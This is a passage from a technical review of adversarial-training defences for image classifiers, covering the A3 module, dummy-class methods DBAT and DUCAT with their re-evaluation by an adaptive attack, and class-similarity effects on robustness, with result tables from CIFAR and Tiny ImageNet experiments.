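With such a large $\tau$, the contrastive loss $L_{\text{cl}}$ stays between 0.598 and 0.798 and is almost linear in $s_- - s_+$. The total loss is the ordinary adversarial training loss plus $L_{\text{rank}}$ and $5L_{\text{cl}}$, so the contrastive term adds about $0.25\,(s_- - s_+)$ plus a constant. AFD happens to use the same weight of 0.25 to push its two sets of features apart.

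### No target for the amplified copy

A wrong-class target specifies a probability for every class, whereas the ranking loss depends only on the probability of the true class. For the dog photograph, an amplified output that gives "dog" 0.1 and "cat" 0.82 has the same ranking loss as one that gives all ten classes 0.1. Forward KL toward the uniform wrong-class target would be far higher for the output that favors "cat".

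While the hinge is active, it changes the amplified logits the way a reversed gradient does, so the logit of the leading wrong class rises most. The contrastive loss only trains the amplified logits to point in a different direction from the attenuated logits of the attacked image, so it doesn't specify a class for the amplified copy either.

The two copies can't move apart freely. Both scaling factors are positive, so a channel that favours "dog" over "cat" in one copy also favours it in the other. Let $A$ be the masked channels' contribution to the gap between the "dog" and "cat" logits, and $B$ the contribution of the rest. After the last block, a ResNet-18 only averages the channels and applies a linear classifier, so, leaving out the constant term, the gaps in the earlier example are

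$$\text{attenuated: } 0.1A + 0.9B, \qquad \text{amplified: } 1.9A + 1.1B$$

The attenuated copy scores "dog" above "cat" and the amplified copy scores "cat" above "dog" only if $-9B < A < -0.58B$. The masked channels would have to contain strong evidence for "cat". A3 could in principle collect misleading features there, even without "cat" as a training target.

To see what the channels contain, Gonçalves and colleagues passed different versions of the activations to the classifier of a finished network, a ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-10 with PGD adversarial training:

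| Activations used | Clean | PGD-20 | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Masked channels only | 32.40% | 19.65% | 15.13% |
| Other channels only | 85.04% | 51.02% | 46.55% |
| Amplified copy | 84.16% | 50.38% | 45.92% |
| Original activations, module switched off | 85.11% | 51.56% | 46.72% |
| Attenuated copy | 84.37% | 58.66% | 47.28% |

Removing the masked channels lowers clean accuracy by only 0.07 points, so they contribute little to the prediction. But predictions made from these channels alone are still correct more than three times as often as random guesses. If the channels mainly held features of wrong classes, their accuracy should be below chance, at least under attack.

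The amplified copy is almost as accurate as the attenuated copy on clean images and only 1.36 points less robust under AutoAttack. The two differ mainly in confidence. On clean images, the amplified copy's correct answers have an average confidence of 94.72%. Under PGD-20, the attenuated copy is right on 58.66% of images, with an average confidence of 60.94%. If the amplified output in the ranking loss comes from the clean image, the trained network must violate the intended ranking on most test images.

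Under PGD-100, the amplified copy's wrong answers have an average confidence of 87.23%, compared with 43.78% for the attenuated copy and 63.77% for a network without A3. Enlarging the logits raises the cross-entropy of a wrong answer without changing the predicted class. The amplified copy could therefore have a higher loss on attacked images even if both copies relied on the same features.

### Variants of the objective

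Gonçalves and colleagues removed each loss in turn, then tried three replacements for the ranking loss. None gives the amplified copy a uniform target or a chosen wrong class, and none uses KL or Jensen–Shannon divergence.

| Loss | Clean | PGD-20 | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full A3 | 84.37% | 58.66% | 47.28% |
| No contrastive loss | 83.57% | 58.02% | 46.70% |
| No ranking loss | 83.49% | 51.41% | 45.41% |
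| $\mathrm{CE}_{\text{att}} - \mathrm{CE}_{\text{amp}}$, no hinge | 84.29% | 52.05% | 46.84% |
| $\mathrm{CE}_{\text{att}}$ only | 84.05% | 53.50% | 46.73% |
| $-\mathrm{CE}_{\text{amp}}$ only | 11.19% | 9.23% | 7.80% |

The last variant leaves the network close to guessing, while the version without the hinge trains normally, even though neither loss has a lower bound. The difference probably comes from the ordinary adversarial training loss, which already contains $\mathrm{CE}_{\text{att}}$ once. In the last variant, maximising the nearly identical $\mathrm{CE}_{\text{amp}}$ cancels most of that term. Without the hinge, $\mathrm{CE}_{\text{att}}$ counts twice and $\mathrm{CE}_{\text{amp}}$ only once, which leaves a net push toward the right answer.

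Removing the ranking loss lowers accuracy under AutoAttack by 1.87 points, but much of that drop may be unrelated to the amplified copy. Using $\mathrm{CE}_{\text{att}}$ alone recovers 1.32 points, and that variant only gives the ordinary adversarial training loss more weight relative to the contrastive loss. Ranking the two copies adds another 0.55 points, about one standard error.

The contrastive loss still uses the amplified copy in that variant. No run removes the copy from both losses, which would show how much the negative reference contributes. Gonçalves and colleagues tried stronger and weaker amplification, and both lowered robust accuracy.

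When the module is switched off after training, the network has 46.72% accuracy under AutoAttack, compared with 44.28% for one trained without A3. About four fifths of the three-point gain therefore comes from changes in the network's other weights, and attenuation at inference adds the remaining 0.56 points.

The learned mask may not matter much in a ResNet-18 either. With a hard threshold that sets each mask value to exactly 0 or 1, AutoAttack accuracy was 46.83%. A hard threshold passes no gradient back to the matrix unless the developer substitutes an approximate one, and the paper describes no substitute. If there was none, the matrix stayed essentially random, yet the module kept most of its benefit. The hard threshold reduced accuracy more in the WideResNet-34-10, from 51.62% to 49.82%.

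### Side-by-side comparison of plug-in defences

Gonçalves and colleagues retrained seven earlier defences with the published code. FTA2C extends FSR by aligning clean and attacked features more closely, while CAS and CIFS suppress channels. FPCM adjusts the high and low frequencies in the features, EMFF combines features from several layers according to their estimated uncertainty, and RiFT fine-tunes a network after adversarial training. The table gives CIFAR-10 results with PGD adversarial training at 8/255.

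| Defence | ResNet-18, clean | ResNet-18, PGD-20 | ResNet-18, AutoAttack | WideResNet, clean | WideResNet, AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 85.04% | 49.12% | 44.28% | 87.57% | 48.18% |
| CAS | 82.45% | 50.02% | 43.40% | 86.43% | 46.62% |
| CIFS | 80.62% | 51.30% | 43.65% | 85.96% | 46.59% |
| FSR | 82.78% | 51.45% | 45.92% | 87.07% | 48.80% |
| FPCM | 85.51% | 49.92% | 46.14% | 87.13% | 47.36% |
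| RiFT | 85.57% | 50.79% | 46.21% | 87.85% | 48.74% |
| EMFF | 81.82% | 51.04% | 45.84% | 86.10% | 49.10% |
| FTA2C | 82.35% | 52.03% | 45.42% | 86.36% | 48.10% |
| A3 | 84.37% | 58.66% | 47.28% | 86.64% | 51.62% |

A3 has the highest AutoAttack accuracy on both networks in the table, but it lowered clean accuracy in 13 of 18 comparisons with the undefended network, across three datasets, two networks and three kinds of adversarial training. Only RiFT raised both clean accuracy and AutoAttack accuracy on both networks in the table.

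FSR lost less clean accuracy than in the original tests by Kim and colleagues, but it also gained less under AutoAttack, 1.64 points instead of 2.30.

A3's lead is less clear on harder datasets. On CIFAR-100 with a ResNet-18, it beat the next best defence by only 0.10 to 0.31 points under AutoAttack. On Tiny ImageNet with a WideResNet, EMFF beat A3 in two of the three kinds of training, reaching 19.99% against 19.07% with TRADES and 21.35% against 20.69% with MART.

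The comparison also appears to contain a copying error. On CIFAR-10, RiFT's seven WideResNet figures are the same for MART as for TRADES, and on CIFAR-100 its MART figures match those for PGD training. Gonçalves and colleagues do not report how much results vary between training runs, so small differences mean little.

### The gap between PGD-20 and AutoAttack

PGD results can be misleading for modules of this kind, as channel suppression shows. CAS and CIFS both raised PGD-20 accuracy on the ResNet-18 but lowered AutoAttack accuracy. In the earlier tests by Kim and colleagues, CAS raised accuracy under the Carlini–Wagner loss from 47.38% to 53.47%, but AutoAttack accuracy only from 44.11% to 44.23%.

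The ResNet-18's accuracy is 11.4 points lower under AutoAttack than under PGD-20 with A3, and 4.8 points lower without it. *Guidance Through Surrogate* reports that the two attacks perform equivalently on networks trained with PGD or TRADES, which don't mask gradients, but the gap without A3 suggests that a difference of a few points is still normal. A3 widened the gap by a factor of 1.7 to 2.4 in five of the six CIFAR-10 comparisons. In the sixth, which used a ResNet-18 trained with TRADES, the gap grew only from 4.6 to 5.8 points.

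The gap depends on the attenuation itself. Switching off the module while keeping the other weights unchanged reduces the gap to 4.8 points. Attenuation adds 7.1 points of accuracy under PGD-20 but only 0.6 under AutoAttack.

The smaller logits might explain this. PGD usually follows the cross-entropy gradient, which weights the direction toward each wrong class by that class's probability. Suppose the logits are 4 for "dog", 3 for "cat" and 0 for the other eight classes. "Cat" then has 72% of the total wrong-class probability. If the module halves all the logits, the share of "cat" falls to 36%, and the attack pushes more toward classes that are further away. PGD uses only the sign of the gradient, and halving the logits doesn't change that sign under the Carlini–Wagner loss. Attenuation adds only 0.7 points under that loss.

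The effect of the module's position also fits this explanation. When Gonçalves and colleagues put A3 after the first block, later layers could restore the scale of the activations, and the gap was only 5.1 points. That network had 85.27% clean accuracy and 47.02% AutoAttack accuracy, making it more accurate than the default on clean images and nearly as robust. On the WideResNet, placing the module one block earlier than usual gave 87.34% clean accuracy and 51.69% AutoAttack accuracy, both slightly better than the default. Gonçalves and colleagues preferred the last block, where PGD accuracy is highest.

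Noise in the mask is another possible cause. Kim and colleagues fix the noise at inference, but the A3 paper doesn't specify whether A3 does. If it varied, each PGD step would follow the gradient of a slightly different network. *A Curious Case of Remarkable Resilience to Gradient Attacks* (2024) found that choosing randomly among three architectures could make standard PGD fail, while AutoAttack remained very effective. With A3's hard threshold, which uses no noise, the gap was 5.4 points. This supports the noise explanation, although the Carlini–Wagner results support the logit explanation.

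### Checks for gradient masking

Gonçalves and colleagues argue that A3 does not rely on masked gradients. Their checks come from Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018), in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, who listed five warning signs:

- One-step attacks do better than multi-step ones.
- Attacks without access to gradients do better than attacks with it.
- Attacks with no limit on the perturbation still fail on some images.
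- Random sampling finds adversarial examples that gradient attacks miss.
- A larger perturbation bound doesn't make attacks more successful.

A3 passed the tests that Gonçalves and colleagues ran. Accuracy fell as they increased the number of PGD steps from 1 to 200 and as they raised the perturbation bound from 2/255 to 64/255. Square, which doesn't use gradients, was the weakest of the four attacks in AutoAttack. They did not report a test with random sampling.

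Another test gives a similar result. *Measuring the False Sense of Security* (2022) treats a very large difference between a one-step attack and AutoAttack as a sign of masking. The difference is 15.2 points with A3 and 12.7 without it, so it is not unusually large with A3.

These results make severe masking unlikely, but they don't explain the gap. The tests with more steps and larger bounds all used the same kind of PGD, so they could miss a weakness in PGD's loss. Athalye and colleagues also warn that their signs of masking may not cover every case. The smooth mask doesn't guarantee useful gradients either, since *A Curious Case of Remarkable Resilience to Gradient Attacks* reports strong masking in fully differentiable networks.

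Even an attack that compares logits directly can fail. *Imbalanced Gradients* (2020) describes cases in which either the gradient that lowers the true-class logit or the one that raises a wrong-class logit outweighs the other and leads the attack toward an image that the network still classifies correctly. The paper proposes an attack that separates the two terms. With A3, accuracy under the Carlini–Wagner loss is still 5.1 points higher than under AutoAttack, so the paper's attack would be a useful addition.

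*Reliable evaluation of adversarial robustness with an ensemble of diverse parameter-free attacks* (Croce and Hein, 2020) identifies badly tuned attacks as another frequent cause of overestimated robustness. AutoAttack avoids much of this problem, so A3's three-point gain under it is better evidence than the 9.5-point gain under PGD-20. But AutoAttack is not tailored to A3. An attacker who knew about the module could switch it off while generating adversarial examples, then test them with it on. That attack would avoid the smaller logits and the noisy mask, and the original activations already give an accurate classifier to attack.

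## Dummy classes that receive adversarial examples

Unlike A3's amplified copy, the outputs added by two other designs are used in the finished network's predictions. For every real class, such as "dog", these designs add a dummy class for attacked pictures of that class, so a CIFAR-10 classifier has 20 outputs instead of 10. If the network predicts "attacked dog", the system returns "dog".

These designs differ greatly from the uniform wrong-class target. They double the size of the last layer and have no separate branch. The label "attacked dog" differs from the ordinary label "dog", but it still identifies the true class, to which the uniform target assigns zero probability.

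### A separate class for attacked images

Levi and Kontorovich (2024), in *Splitting the Difference on Adversarial Training*, call their method Double Boundary Adversarial Training (DBAT). They argue that attacked dogs look so different to a network from clean dogs that one class for both needs a very complicated boundary. With K real classes, numbered so that class y has the dummy class y+K, training works as follows:

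1. For each clean image with label y, pick a target at random from the 2K classes, leaving out y and y+K.
2. Run ten steps of PGD toward that target to get an adversarial example.
3. Give the adversarial example the label y+K, and keep the label y for the clean image.
4. Update the network on both images with ordinary cross-entropy.

Adversarial training normally uses untargeted attacks, which only push an image away from its true class. Levi and Kontorovich point out that such an attack might just push an image of a dog into the "attacked dog" class, which is one reason they use random targets.

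At inference, DBAT takes the larger of the two probabilities in each pair and returns the real class of the pair with the highest value. Adding the two probabilities would sometimes give a different answer. If "dog" has 0.30, "attacked dog" 0.25, "cat" 0.40 and "attacked cat" 0.05, DBAT returns "cat", but summing each pair would return "dog", by 0.55 to 0.45.

Levi and Kontorovich support the split with a bound from learning theory. Suppose a developer trains one yes-or-no classifier for each class on n images, using a family of classifiers with complexity V (its Vapnik–Chervonenkis dimension). With probability 1−δ, the error of every classifier on new images exceeds its training error by at most a constant times

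$$\sqrt{\frac{V+\log(K/\delta)}{n}}$$

If each class is the union of two simpler regions with complexity V/2, the developer can train 2K classifiers instead, one for each region. The numerator becomes $V/2+\log(2K/\delta)$, so the complexity term halves while the logarithm grows by only 0.69. With V = 1,000, ten classes and δ = 0.05, the bound shrinks by 29%.

The argument assumes that the attacker chose a fixed way of perturbing images before seeing any data. Levi and Kontorovich concede that this is not entirely realistic. A real attacker adapts to the finished network and can look for perturbed dog images that fall outside both regions.

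The table shows accuracy at a perturbation bound of 8/255, using a WideResNet-34-10 for the two CIFAR datasets and a ResNet-18 for SVHN. The AutoAttack figures for DBAT come from attacks that take the mapping into account. Levi and Kontorovich did not test on Tiny ImageNet.

| Training method | CIFAR-10, clean | CIFAR-10, AutoAttack | CIFAR-100, clean | CIFAR-100, AutoAttack | SVHN, clean | SVHN, AutoAttack |
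|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 95.43% | 0% | 79.30% | 0% | 96.85% | 0% |
| PGD | 85.10% | 51.52% | 56.73% | 24.12% | 89.90% | 45.25% |
| TRADES | 84.92% | 53.08% | 58.24% | 24.90% | 90.35% | 49.50% |
| DBAT | 95.01% | 40.08% | 75.18% | 18.17% | 96.86% | 40.49% |

DBAT keeps nearly all the clean accuracy of ordinary training on CIFAR-10 and SVHN, but it is 5 to 13 points less robust than the two standard methods. Levi and Kontorovich say they are not trying to match the most robust networks. The CIFAR-10 result is still a good compromise between clean and robust accuracy. A developer could also compromise by choosing at random, for each image, between the ordinary network and the one trained with PGD, but to reach 95.01% clean accuracy, the system would have to use the ordinary network almost every time, and its robust accuracy would be about 2%.

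Giving the adversarial examples more weight in the loss makes DBAT more robust but less accurate on clean images. With eight times the usual weight, it scored 92.56% on clean images and 45.91% under AutoAttack. With a tenth of the usual weight, it scored 96.81% and 18.40%. Generalist, a method that combines the weights of a network trained on clean images with those of one trained on attacked images, scored 91.03% and 52.91% in the same comparison. That is 1.5 points lower on clean images than the more robust version of DBAT and seven points higher under AutoAttack.

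DBAT's accuracy on CIFAR-10 was 54.61% under PGD, 14.5 points higher than under AutoAttack. For TRADES, the difference was only 2.5 points. Levi and Kontorovich attribute DBAT's larger gap to its dummy classes, which the network learned from PGD examples and so work better against PGD than against other attacks.

### Labels that split probability between the two classes

Dummy Classes-based Adversarial Training (DUCAT) is a similar design with softer labels. Wang, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *New Paradigm of Adversarial Training*, a different group from the one behind AAT, divide the label of each image between the real class and its dummy class:

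| Image | Probability on "dog" | Probability on "attacked dog" |
|---|---|---|
| Clean dog | $\beta_1$ | $1-\beta_1$ |
| Attacked dog | $1-\beta_2$ | $\beta_2$ |

All other classes get zero. By default, $\beta_1 = 0.75$ and $\beta_2 = 1$, so only the clean image's label is split. The loss is the average of the cross-entropies for the clean and the attacked image. At inference, the system takes the highest of the 2K outputs and, if it belongs to a dummy class, returns the corresponding real class. This rule is equivalent to DBAT's.

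Rearranging the loss makes clearer what DUCAT trains. For an image whose label has $\beta$ on the real class, let $s = p_y + p_{y+K}$ be the total probability of the pair. Then

$$-\beta\log p_y-(1-\beta)\log p_{y+K} = \underbrace{-\log s}_{\text{which class}}\; \underbrace{-\,\beta\log\frac{p_y}{s}-(1-\beta)\log\frac{p_{y+K}}{s}}_{\text{clean or attacked}}$$

The first term is the ordinary classification loss, with "dog" and "attacked dog" counted as one class. The rest trains the network to tell clean dogs from attacked ones. DUCAT is therefore close to adversarial training on an equal mix of clean and attacked images, with an attack detector added. Wang and colleagues describe it as dropping the assumption that clean and attacked images belong to the same class, but the first term still treats them as one class.

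Even so, the detector could help on clean images. The "dog" output mainly handles clean pictures, so it can use non-robust features, which are informative there. The "attacked dog" output handles pictures in which those features are misleading, and it can learn to rely on the robust ones. Clean accuracy can then recover because the prediction still draws on an output that uses non-robust features. But the "cat" output would also respond to non-robust features of cats, so if an attacker adds these to a picture of a dog without triggering "attacked dog", the network may well predict "cat".

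### Overfitting with hard labels

Wang and colleagues also tried hard labels, which put all the probability on "dog" for a clean image of a dog and on "attacked dog" for an attacked one. The network was surprisingly accurate on clean images and under PGD-10, the attack they used in training, but its accuracy collapsed under AutoAttack. They conclude that the network had memorised its training examples and learned to recognise PGD-10 rather than to withstand attacks in general.

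The rearranged loss supports this explanation. Suppose a network always identifies the class but can't distinguish clean images from attacked ones. With hard labels, its lowest possible average loss is 0.693, which it gets by giving the class and its dummy a probability of 0.5 each. A network that can also distinguish the images gets a loss of zero, and the easiest way to distinguish them may be to detect traces of one particular attack. With DUCAT's default split labels, the two losses are 0.662 and 0.281. The benefit of detecting attacks therefore falls from 0.693 to 0.380, which leaves more than half of the incentive to overfit.

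However, hard labels alone can't explain the collapse, because DBAT uses them too and did not collapse. Its random targets don't explain the difference. When Levi and Kontorovich trained with untargeted attacks, robust accuracy rose from 40.08% to 44.13%, while clean accuracy fell from 95.01% to 92.18%. DBAT also differs from the failed version of DUCAT in its network, training schedule and averaging of weights over training, any of which could matter.

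The timing of the dummy labels in DUCAT also suggests that overfitting remains a problem. Wang and colleagues train for 130 epochs and, on CIFAR-10, introduce the dummy labels only at epoch 105, after ordinary adversarial training. When they started at epoch 100, accuracy under AutoAttack was up to 20 points lower than under PGD-10. Starting at epoch 120 left too little time to learn, which lowered both clean and robust accuracy.

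### The claim that 40% of adversarial examples resist their original class

Wang and colleagues base the case for dummy classes on an experiment with four ResNet-18 networks, each trained on CIFAR-10 with a different method: PGD, TRADES, MART or Cons-AT. Cons-AT trains a network to give similar outputs for attacked versions of two random alterations of the same image. For more than 80% of test images, a PGD-10 attack fooled either all four networks or none. Wang and colleagues report that up to 40% of adversarial examples are never assigned their original class, and infer that requiring this assignment is too strict.

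The agreement is much greater than chance would produce. The four networks misclassified about 47% of attacked images on average. If their errors were independent, all four would be wrong on 5% of images and all four right on 8%. Adversarial examples made against one network fooled the other three far more often if they had fooled that network.

But some images are harder to classify than others, and networks with the same architecture and training data will tend to fail on the same ones. Many of the failures may not depend on the attack, because the four networks misclassified 19% of clean test images on average, and Wang and colleagues seem to have included those images in their count.

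The failures also don't show that the assignment is impossible. The WideResNet that leads RobustBench has no dummy classes, yet it fails on only 26.29% of CIFAR-10 test images under AutoAttack, a stronger test than PGD-10. If all four small networks fail on the same 40% of images, this larger network must classify at least a third of those correctly. Extra training images and a larger network can therefore solve part of the problem that Wang and colleagues attribute to the labels.

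### The results first reported for DUCAT

Wang and colleagues added DUCAT to the same four training methods on three datasets. The table gives accuracy without and with DUCAT for a ResNet-18 at 8/255, averaged over three training runs.

| Dataset and training method | Clean | PGD-10 | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, PGD | 82.92% → 88.81% | 51.81% → 65.10% | 46.74% → 58.61% |
| CIFAR-10, TRADES | 79.67% → 77.74% | 52.14% → 52.66% | 47.62% → 48.17% |
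| CIFAR-10, MART | 77.93% → 80.65% | 53.61% → 58.42% | 46.70% → 50.18% |
| CIFAR-10, Cons-AT | 83.42% → 89.51% | 53.20% → 66.83% | 47.72% → 57.18% |
| CIFAR-100, PGD | 56.56% → 70.71% | 29.27% → 33.17% | 25.02% → 25.20% |
| CIFAR-100, TRADES | 55.39% → 55.41% | 29.61% → 30.69% | 24.51% → 25.23% |
| CIFAR-100, MART | 49.83% → 56.73% | 30.60% → 41.78% | 25.00% → 27.44% |
| CIFAR-100, Cons-AT | 58.53% → 72.29% | 29.99% → 33.98% | 25.39% → 25.66% |
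| Tiny ImageNet, PGD | 46.32% → 56.18% | 21.75% → 24.23% | 17.07% → 18.68% |
| Tiny ImageNet, TRADES | 46.75% → 46.90% | 21.62% → 22.38% | 16.60% → 17.27% |
| Tiny ImageNet, MART | 39.70% → 43.37% | 22.98% → 25.23% | 17.18% → 18.41% |
| Tiny ImageNet, Cons-AT | 46.54% → 59.64% | 22.58% → 25.40% | 17.60% → 18.92% |

On these figures, DUCAT is the most successful design discussed so far. With PGD training on CIFAR-10, it raises accuracy by almost six points on clean images and almost 12 under AutoAttack. Training takes 13% longer on average across the four methods. On the larger datasets, accuracy rises substantially on clean images but by only 0.2 to 2.4 points under AutoAttack. For a WideResNet-28-10 trained with PGD on Tiny ImageNet, DUCAT lowered AutoAttack accuracy from 20.00% to 18.65%.

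DUCAT improves TRADES only slightly. Wang and colleagues think this is because TRADES generates its adversarial examples by maximising its own penalty, which produces images near the boundary between classes. Such images don't form a distinct cluster that a dummy class could learn.

Two of Wang and colleagues' additional tests should have raised doubts about the large gains. One used targeted attacks with a randomly chosen class for each image. For PGD training on CIFAR-10, DUCAT had raised accuracy under untargeted PGD-10 by 13.3 points, but it lowered accuracy under PGD-10 toward a random real class from 73.02% to 70.23%. Averaged over the four training methods, accuracy under the targeted attack was about the same with DUCAT (72.54%) as without it (72.61%). Wang and colleagues conclude that untargeted attacks are still the greater danger, since they cause more errors. But a single random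 target is a weak attack on any network, because the target class may look nothing like the image. It is more informative to compare networks trained with and without DUCAT under the same targeted attack, where DUCAT had no advantage.

The other test used larger perturbations. At 32/255, four times the bound used in training, the network trained with PGD had 0.39% accuracy under AutoAttack without DUCAT and 6.74% with it. At 16/255, the figures were 13.70% and 28.00%. Wang and colleagues took this as a sign that the network had learned general features of attacked images. The same results would also be expected if the attacks were pushing images into the dummy class paired with their true class, where a larger perturbation does no more damage.

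### Why standard attacks overestimate these defences

A re-evaluation in *Dummy-Aware Weighted Attack (DAWA)* (Yu, Feng and colleagues, March 2026) supports the second explanation. A standard attack counts as successful once any other output exceeds the output for the true class. For a picture of a dog, the easiest such output to raise is "attacked dog". When the network predicts "attacked dog", the attack records a success, but the system maps that prediction back to "dog" and the evaluation counts the image as correctly classified. The system misclassifies the image only when some other output exceeds both "dog" and "attacked dog", and the standard attack doesn't optimize for that.

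DUCAT's split label strengthens this diversion. The training target for a clean dog image gives "attacked dog" a probability of 0.25 and gives zero to every class other than "dog" and "attacked dog". An attack on cross-entropy weights each rival class by its predicted probability, so if the network matched this target exactly, the attack would at first push the image only toward "attacked dog".

An attack with the Carlini–Wagner loss, which considers only the highest-scoring competing class, should be even less effective. Yu and colleagues found that the CIFAR-10 network trained with PGD and DUCAT kept 73.03% accuracy under 100 steps of that attack, compared with 62.71% under 100 steps of PGD. On the network trained with MART, where DUCAT's reported gains were smaller, the two attacks were about equally effective. All four attacks in AutoAttack use the same mistaken criterion for success,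 so combining them doesn't solve the problem.

DAWA corrects the criterion and attacks the real class and its dummy class together. Yu and colleagues ran it on three of the four kinds of DUCAT network, once with 100 steps and once with 1,000. The table compares their results with the AutoAttack figures Wang and colleagues reported for the same training without DUCAT. All figures are robust accuracy at 8/255.

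| Dataset and training method | Without DUCAT, AutoAttack | With DUCAT, AutoAttack | With DUCAT, DAWA (100 steps) | With DUCAT, DAWA (1,000 steps) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, PGD | 46.74% | 58.61% | 32.01% | 29.52% |
| CIFAR-10, MART | 46.70% | 50.18% | 40.65% | 39.83% |
| CIFAR-10, Cons-AT | 47.72% | 57.18% | 34.04% | 31.32% |
| CIFAR-100, PGD | 25.02% | 25.20% | 16.56% | 10.55% |
| CIFAR-100, MART | 25.00% | 27.44% | 20.92% | 17.33% |
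| CIFAR-100, Cons-AT | 25.39% | 25.66% | 19.16% | 14.21% |

The corrected figures are 10 to 29 points below the AutoAttack figures for the same networks. All six are also 7 to 17 points below the figures for the same training without DUCAT. Networks trained without DUCAT have no dummy classes, so the flaw in AutoAttack's criterion doesn't affect them. DUCAT therefore made all six networks less robust, although it had appeared to make them more robust. On CIFAR-10, the methods with the largest reported gains also had the largest overestimates.

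DUCAT still raises clean accuracy and works as a compromise, but less well than the first results suggested. Wang and colleagues put the clean accuracy of an ordinary ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 at about 95%. Choosing at random between that network and the PGD-trained one could match DUCAT's clean accuracy of 88.81%, but robust accuracy would be about 24%, below DUCAT's corrected 29.52%. For MART, the same calculation gives a robust accuracy of 39.3%, almost the same as DUCAT's corrected 39.83%.

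An introductory chart in the re-evaluation by Yu and colleagues gives different numbers for the CIFAR-10 network trained with PGD and DUCAT: 56.80% under AutoAttack, 35.60% under the shorter version of DAWA and 26.42% under the longer one. These may come from a separate run, and they support the same conclusion. Yu and colleagues did not report results for TRADES with DUCAT, for Tiny ImageNet or for DBAT.

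### Whether the attacker may know the mapping

Wang and colleagues don't appear to have published a reply, but the May 2025 revision of their paper contains a possible answer. They assume that an attacker knows the network's architecture, weights, gradients and training data, but not which dummy class belongs to which real class. The mapping takes place outside the network, and a developer could number the dummy classes in any order. An attacker would then have to work out the pairs by querying the system.

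Keeping the pairing secret is weak protection. DUCAT trains the network to assign a quarter of the probability to "attacked dog" for a clean image of a dog, so anyone who has the weights can read the pairing from its outputs. Hiding the list of ten pairs also does not make the classifier itself more robust.

Levi and Kontorovich had already measured how much this assumption matters. They ran AutoAttack on DBAT with three levels of knowledge about the mapping:

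| Attacker's knowledge of the mapping | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | SVHN |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ignores it | 50.31% | 23.16% | 56.60% |
| Knows it exists and guesses the rule | 47.82% | 20.87% | 48.58% |
| Knows the rule | 40.08% | 18.17% | 40.49% |

An attack that ignores the mapping raises measured robustness by 10 points on CIFAR-10 and 16 on SVHN. On SVHN, this would make DBAT look more robust than TRADES, which scored 49.50%, when DBAT is nine points less robust. Levi and Kontorovich consider the fully informed attacker unrealistic, because a developer could keep the mapping private or change it at any time, but they use that attacker for their main results.

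Changing the rule would probably not help much against an attacker who knows the new rule. When Levi and Kontorovich added the two probabilities in each pair instead of taking the larger one, and gave the attacker the new rule, robust accuracy was 39.81% on CIFAR-10 and 36.00% on SVHN.

### Evaluating an output that stays in use

The same problem can affect any output meant to absorb perturbations. If the output influences the answer at inference, an evaluation must attack the whole system's final answer, including any mapping or decision rule applied after the network. The attack must search for images that remain misclassified after the mapping. If the evaluation applies the mapping only when counting errors, the attack will stop at images that the system can still classify correctly.

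How much extra work an attack takes depends on the defense's design. With AFD, only the main output remains to be attacked. FSR's correction module stays inside the network, so a gradient attack on the final output passes through it. AAT's detection rule, like DUCAT's mapping, works on the network's outputs, but the published test of AAT used attacks only on the standard output.

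## Whether the wrong classes should be treated equally

For a picture of a dog, the uniform wrong-class target gives "cat" and "truck" the same probability, although dogs look much more like cats than trucks. Attacks on robust networks follow such similarities, and some adversarial training methods make networks more robust by building these similarities into the labels. These methods change the main classifier's targets, so the evidence only partly applies to an auxiliary branch that has a different purpose and that developers delete after training.

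### Where attacked images end up

Attacks produce some wrong classes far more often than others. *Clustering Effect of (Linearized) Adversarial Robust Models* (2021) found that PGD-20 at 8/255 easily made an adversarially trained ResNet-18 mistake one of CIFAR-10's six animal classes for another, but almost never made it mistake a vehicle for an animal. *Analysis and Applications of Class-wise Robustness in Adversarial Training* (2021) also found that errors were concentrated among related classes, especially cats and dogs. The errors were roughly symmetric on all six of its datasets, meaning that if attacks often made models mistake cats for dogs, they also often made them mistake dogs for cats.

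*Exploring Misclassifications of Robust Neural Networks to Enhance Adversarial Attacks* (2021) averaged the errors of many published robust models and found a similar symmetry. Attacks mostly succeeded on birds, cats, deer and dogs, while the models often still recognised planes, cars, horses, ships and trucks.

*Improving Adversarial Training from the Perspective of Class-Flipping Distribution* (Zhou, Wang and colleagues, 2025) reports that each class has a highly misleading wrong class, and that the pattern of errors differs significantly between classes. To design better training attacks, the method counts how often images of each class flip to each wrong class. It then aims the attacks at the most misleading one and scales the perturbation bound by the share of images that flip to it. The method doesn't require soft labels.

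The uniform target does not reflect this pattern. It puts four ninths of the probability on vehicles when the image is a dog and two thirds on animals when the image is a car, even though attacks on cars almost never make the model predict an animal.

### Features that several classes share

Similar classes share features. Cars and trucks both have wheels, for example, so wheels help a classifier rule out frogs but can't help it tell a car from a truck. *Identifying and Understanding Cross-Class Features in Adversarial Training* (Wei, Guo and Wang, 2025) distinguishes these cross-class features from class-specific ones, such as a deer's antlers.

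To measure how much a network relies on shared features, Wei and colleagues use its last layer, which computes each class's logit as a weighted sum of features. For an attacked image of class $i$, they multiply each feature by its weight for that class, then average the resulting list over all test images of the class to get a vector $A_i$. The overlap between two classes is the cosine similarity of their vectors:

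$$C_{ij} = \frac{A_i\cdot A_j}{\lVert A_i\rVert\,\lVert A_j\rVert}, \qquad \mathrm{CAS} = \sum_{i\ne j}\max(C_{ij},0)$$

Ten classes form 90 ordered pairs, so class attribution similarity (CAS) is at most 90. The table gives CAS and robust accuracy for networks that Wei and colleagues trained on CIFAR-10 at three perturbation bounds. "Best" is the point in training with the highest robust accuracy on test images.

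| Training bound | CAS, epoch 10 | CAS, best | CAS, last | Robust, epoch 10 | Robust, best | Robust, last |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8/255 | 16.7 | 25.6 | 9.0 | 36.9% | 47.8% | 42.5% |
| 12/255 | 15.6 | 18.9 | 8.7 | 29.8% | 38.7% | 34.1% |
| 16/255 | 14.4 | 17.5 | 8.4 | 23.8% | 31.3% | 28.1% |

In each case, CAS and robust accuracy rise together and later fall together. The late fall in robust accuracy is called robust overfitting because accuracy on attacked training images keeps rising. Wei and colleagues think that both kinds of feature help while the loss is high. Later, the wheels in a picture of a car become a problem because they also raise the "truck" logit, but the label gives "truck" a probability of zero. Training can then lower the loss further by relying less on wheels.

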